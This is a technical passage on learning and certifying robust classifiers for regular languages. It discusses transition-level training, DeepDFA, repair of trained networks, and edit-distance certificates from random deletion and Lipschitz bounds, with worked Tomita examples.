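Different training might remove some of the classifier's weaknesses, which filtering leaves in place. *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages* (Dan, Bastani and Roth, 2022) compares two ways of learning a regular language. A whole-string learner is trained only on strings and their labels. A transition learner is also given the DFA's state after every symbol. It learns to predict the next state from the current state and symbol, and composes these predictions to classify a string.

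The automaton for Tomita-4 has eight transitions and four states, each of which either accepts or rejects. A learner of this automaton, unlike a whole-string learner, has a finite list of facts to learn. If it gets all twelve right, it classifies every string correctly, however much the test strings differ from the training strings.

Dan and colleagues support this with two bounds on the test error. Let T be the length of the strings, |S| the number of states, and ε the largest difference, at any state, between the symbol probabilities in training and in testing. The bounds are

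whole strings: training error + 2T·|S|^(T+1)·ε;

transitions: training errors added over all steps + 2T²·ε.

For four states, ten symbols and ε = 0.001, the added term is about 84,000 in the first bound and 0.2 in the second. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the first bound is useless here.

However, the exponential term comes from a loose proof. In a DFA, the prefix determines the state, so we can switch from the training probabilities to the test probabilities one symbol at a time, as with the hybrid machines in the formula for transition importance. Each switch adds at most ε, so the total is at most T·ε, or 0.01 in the example. This is smaller than the term for transitions, so the two bounds don't show that learning transitions generalises better.

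The experiments are more persuasive. Dan and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,200 strings from languages in which the number of zeros must be a multiple of 3, 4 or 5. They trained a second version to predict the DFA's state after each symbol as well. Both versions correctly classified all test strings from the training distribution. The researchers then changed the distribution of the accepted test strings, which made them longer on average, and left the rejected ones unchanged.

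| Zeros must be a multiple of | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, labels and states | Accepted strings only, labels only | Accepted strings only, labels and states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.1% | 98.7% | 32% | 97% |
| 4 | 64.6% | 97.6% | 29% | 95% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 93.0% | 30% | 86% |

The last two columns follow from the first two if the networks remain perfect on the unchanged half of the test. The LSTM trained only on labels therefore rejects about two thirds of the accepted strings after the shift.

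Their experiment on a parity language suggests a reason. In training, about a fifth of the symbols in accepted strings were ones, while rejected strings contained many more. In the shifted data, accepted strings also contained many ones, so a network that used ones as a clue would wrongly reject them. More examples from the training distribution didn't help, and accuracy on the shifted strings stayed at around 66% from 2,800 examples onward.

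Training on states requires the true DFA, which supplies the states. Dan and colleagues also tried an extra task that doesn't need the DFA, counting the zeros, which raised accuracy on the parity language by 5 to 8 points. One could instead take the states from an extracted automaton, but the network would then learn the automaton's mistakes. None of these tests involves an attacker, so they show robustness to a change in distribution but not to edits chosen to cause errors.

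### Repairing a trained network

According to *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), RNNRepair finds training examples that strongly influence a trained network's wrong predictions and uses them to retrain the network to correct its errors. It addresses errors on whole inputs and on segments of them.

*DeepSeer* helps a person find the cause of an error. It groups the hidden vectors into the states of a finite-state machine and shows which words and phrases are common in each state. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used it identified the reasons for misclassifications more accurately than those who used LIME, a tool that explains one prediction at a time with a simpler model.

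Even when a developer diagnoses an error correctly, retraining the network to fix it can introduce other errors, because retraining changes weights that the network uses for many strings. The developer therefore has to repeat earlier robustness tests on the retrained network. An automaton extracted before retraining may also no longer describe the network.

### Training a network that becomes an automaton

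Omlin and Giles built a known DFA into a network by setting its weights by hand. *DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) learns a DFA from labelled strings, using a network whose parameters turn into a transition table.

The network's hidden vector holds a probability for each state. Each input symbol has its own transition matrix, and the network multiplies the hidden vector by the matrix for the current symbol. It computes the rows of these matrices from trainable scores z:

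probability of moving to state j = e^(z_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(z_k/τ).

The temperature τ controls how close a row is to a single transition. For a row with scores 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first state has a probability of 0.71 at τ = 1, 0.95 at τ = 0.5 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.1. Training starts at τ = 1, where gradients work well, and then lowers the temperature. At the end, Umili and Capobianco read off the DFA and minimise it.

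They present gradual cooling as a way to avoid a sudden rounding step that might make the automaton behave differently from the trained network. But they multiply the temperature by 0.999 once per epoch (one pass through the training data) for at most 200 epochs, which only lowers it to about 0.82. At that temperature, the row in our example still has a probability of 0.79 for its preferred state, so most of the rounding must happen at the end. This doesn't invalidate their results, because they test the final DFA, and they report that the network and its rounded version already have equal accuracy at a temperature of about 0.8.

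On all seven Tomita grammars, *DeepDFA* produced DFAs with the correct number of states and 100% test accuracy in each of five runs, even when 1% of the training labels were wrong. On Tomita-5, it tolerated up to 15% wrong labels. Umili and Capobianco also generated larger DFAs at random and compared *DeepDFA* with the L* method of Weiss and colleagues, applied to trained recurrent networks.

| States in generated DFA | Symbols | Accuracy, *DeepDFA* | Accuracy, L* | Accuracy, *DeepDFA*, 1% wrong labels | States found by *DeepDFA*, 1% wrong labels |
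|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 11.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 99.9% | 69.5% | 96.0% | 34.9 |
| 30 | 2 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 22.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 100% | 61.7% | 98.7% | 55.1 |

The results with correct labels are averages of the best five of ten runs, while those with wrong labels include all ten. The difference therefore overstates the harm done by the wrong labels. Even so, wrong labels can leave a DFA with many unnecessary states.

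The main advantage for robustness is that the final classifier is itself a DFA, so there is no need to measure fidelity. One can calculate its exact robustness radius at any string, find its critical patterns, or compare it with a rule on strings of every length. Comparing a 100-state classifier with the four-state DFA for Tomita-4 requires checking at most 400 pairs of states. If the classifier is wrong anywhere, this search finds a shortest misclassified string.

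The language must be regular, or close to it. The alphabet must also be small, because a version with 100 states needs 10,000 transition scores per symbol. At that size, the 20,995-word vocabulary of the Rotten Tomatoes reviews that Dong and colleagues used would require about 210 million scores. The user also has to allow many more states than the language needs. For one DFA with 20 states, the best results required allowing at least 70.

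### Certificates from random deletion

A classifier that remains a neural network needs a different kind of guarantee. A certificate of radius r at a string x proves that the network gives the same label to every string within r edits of x.

*RS-Del* (2023) obtains such certificates by randomised smoothing. It deletes each symbol of the input independently with probability p, classifies what is left, repeats this many times, and chooses the final label by vote. The guarantee applies to this voting classifier, not to the original network.

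We can derive a certificate for r substitutions in three steps.

1. The original and the edited string differ in r symbols and share all the others.
2. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all r differing symbols. The strings that remain then have the same distribution in both cases, so the votes do too.
3. The votes can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − pʳ.

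If F(x) is the expected share of votes for the chosen label, an edited string x′ therefore satisfies

F(x′) ≥ F(x) − (1 − pʳ).

Insertions and deletions can't lower the share by more than this. With two labels and a simple majority, the certificate holds as long as the right-hand side stays above ½.

| Deletion probability p | Words left from a text of 200 | Edits certified if F = 1 | Edits certified if F = 0.95 |
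|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 68 | 59 |

The network must therefore classify the text from a small fraction of it. This may still work for identifying a topic or an opinion, because many words indicate the same class. The certificate also requires many runs of the network, and it is valid only with high probability, because the defender must estimate F from a finite number of votes.

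*RS-Del* covers two classes and lets the defender replace the simple majority with another threshold, which trades errors in one class for errors in the other. *CERT-ED* (2024) extends the method to several classes and deletes tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model processes. A fixed deletion rate does not suit all text lengths equally well. Deleting 90% of the words leaves 20 words of a 200-word text but only one word of a ten-word text. *AdaptDel* (2025) therefore uses a rate that can adapt to the input. The original and edited strings may then have different rates, so the simple calculation above no longer applies.

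Random deletion is a poor fit for Tomita-5 because it destroys the parity that determines the label. The true DFA accepts a string with ten a's and ten b's, but if each symbol is deleted with probability 0.9, it accepts what remains with probability 0.307. For a string with nine a's and ten b's, which is not in the language, that probability is 0.314. Even the true DFA is therefore useless as the classifier inside the vote.

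### Certificates from limiting the effect of an edit

A second approach limits how much one edit can change the network's output. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (the edit distance used so far), apply it to convolutional text classifiers, which slide small filters along the text. They calculate the largest change one edit can cause in each layer, and during training they divide the layer's output by that number. One edit can then change each class's score by at most 1.

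If the leading class is M points ahead and each edit can reduce that lead by at most 2, then fewer than M/2 edits can't change the label. Computing this certificate takes one run of the network. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) prints the condition as |f_i(x) − f_j(y)| ≤ K·d(x, y), where f_i and f_j are class scores, d is the edit distance and K is at most 1. But i and j must be the same class, because otherwise setting y = x would force all classes to have equal scores.

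Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their method on AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. They report that the method is 10,000 times faster than earlier ones. The network was both correct and certified for 38.80% of the texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. These percentages are low, considering that one edit changes only one character of an article, but they are lower bounds on robustness, since a text without a certificate may still be safe.

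A tiny convolutional classifier for Tomita-4 shows how a certificate can miss real robustness. The classifier counts the three-symbol windows that equal bbb and rejects the string if the count is above ½. One edit can change this count by at most 3.

- The string bbbbbb has four such windows. After one edit at least one remains, so the certificate has radius 1. This is the best possible, because two edits can bring the string into the language.
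- The string bbbabbb also needs two edits, but it has only two windows, so the classifier gets no certificate.
- The string aaaaaaaa has no windows. As far as the limit of 3 shows, one edit might create some, so there is no certificate here either, although changing the true label takes three edits.

### Where no certificate can help

Better bounds can close gaps like these, but the language itself limits the radius that can be certified for a correct classifier. Suppose one edit turns x into a string with a different true label. A certificate of radius 1 at x proves that the classifier gives both strings the same label, so the classifier must be wrong on one of them. A correct classifier can have a certificate of radius r only at strings whose robustness radius under the true DFA is larger than r.

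For Tomita-5, every string has a radius of 1, so a perfect classifier has a certified accuracy of 0% at one edit. For Tomita-4, 41 of the 256 strings of length 8 (28 accepted and 13 rejected) keep their true label under any single edit, so no perfect classifier can have a certified accuracy above 16% on this set. The limit is much less strict for long rejected strings, which are many edits away from the language.

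In such languages, guaranteeing that labels are correct is more useful than guaranteeing that they stay constant. If the classifier is a DFA, as in *DeepDFA*, extending the shortest-path search for the robustness radius gives this guarantee. Each node in the search graph records the position in the string, the classifier's state and the true DFA's state, and the search finds the fewest edits that produce a string on which the two machines disagree. For a string of length 200 and two four-state machines, the graph has only 3,216 nodes. If the classifier contains the engineer's mistake 4a→1, the search starting from abbb finds abbba after one edit. If the classifier is exactly right, the search finds no disagreement at any distance, even for Tomita-5.
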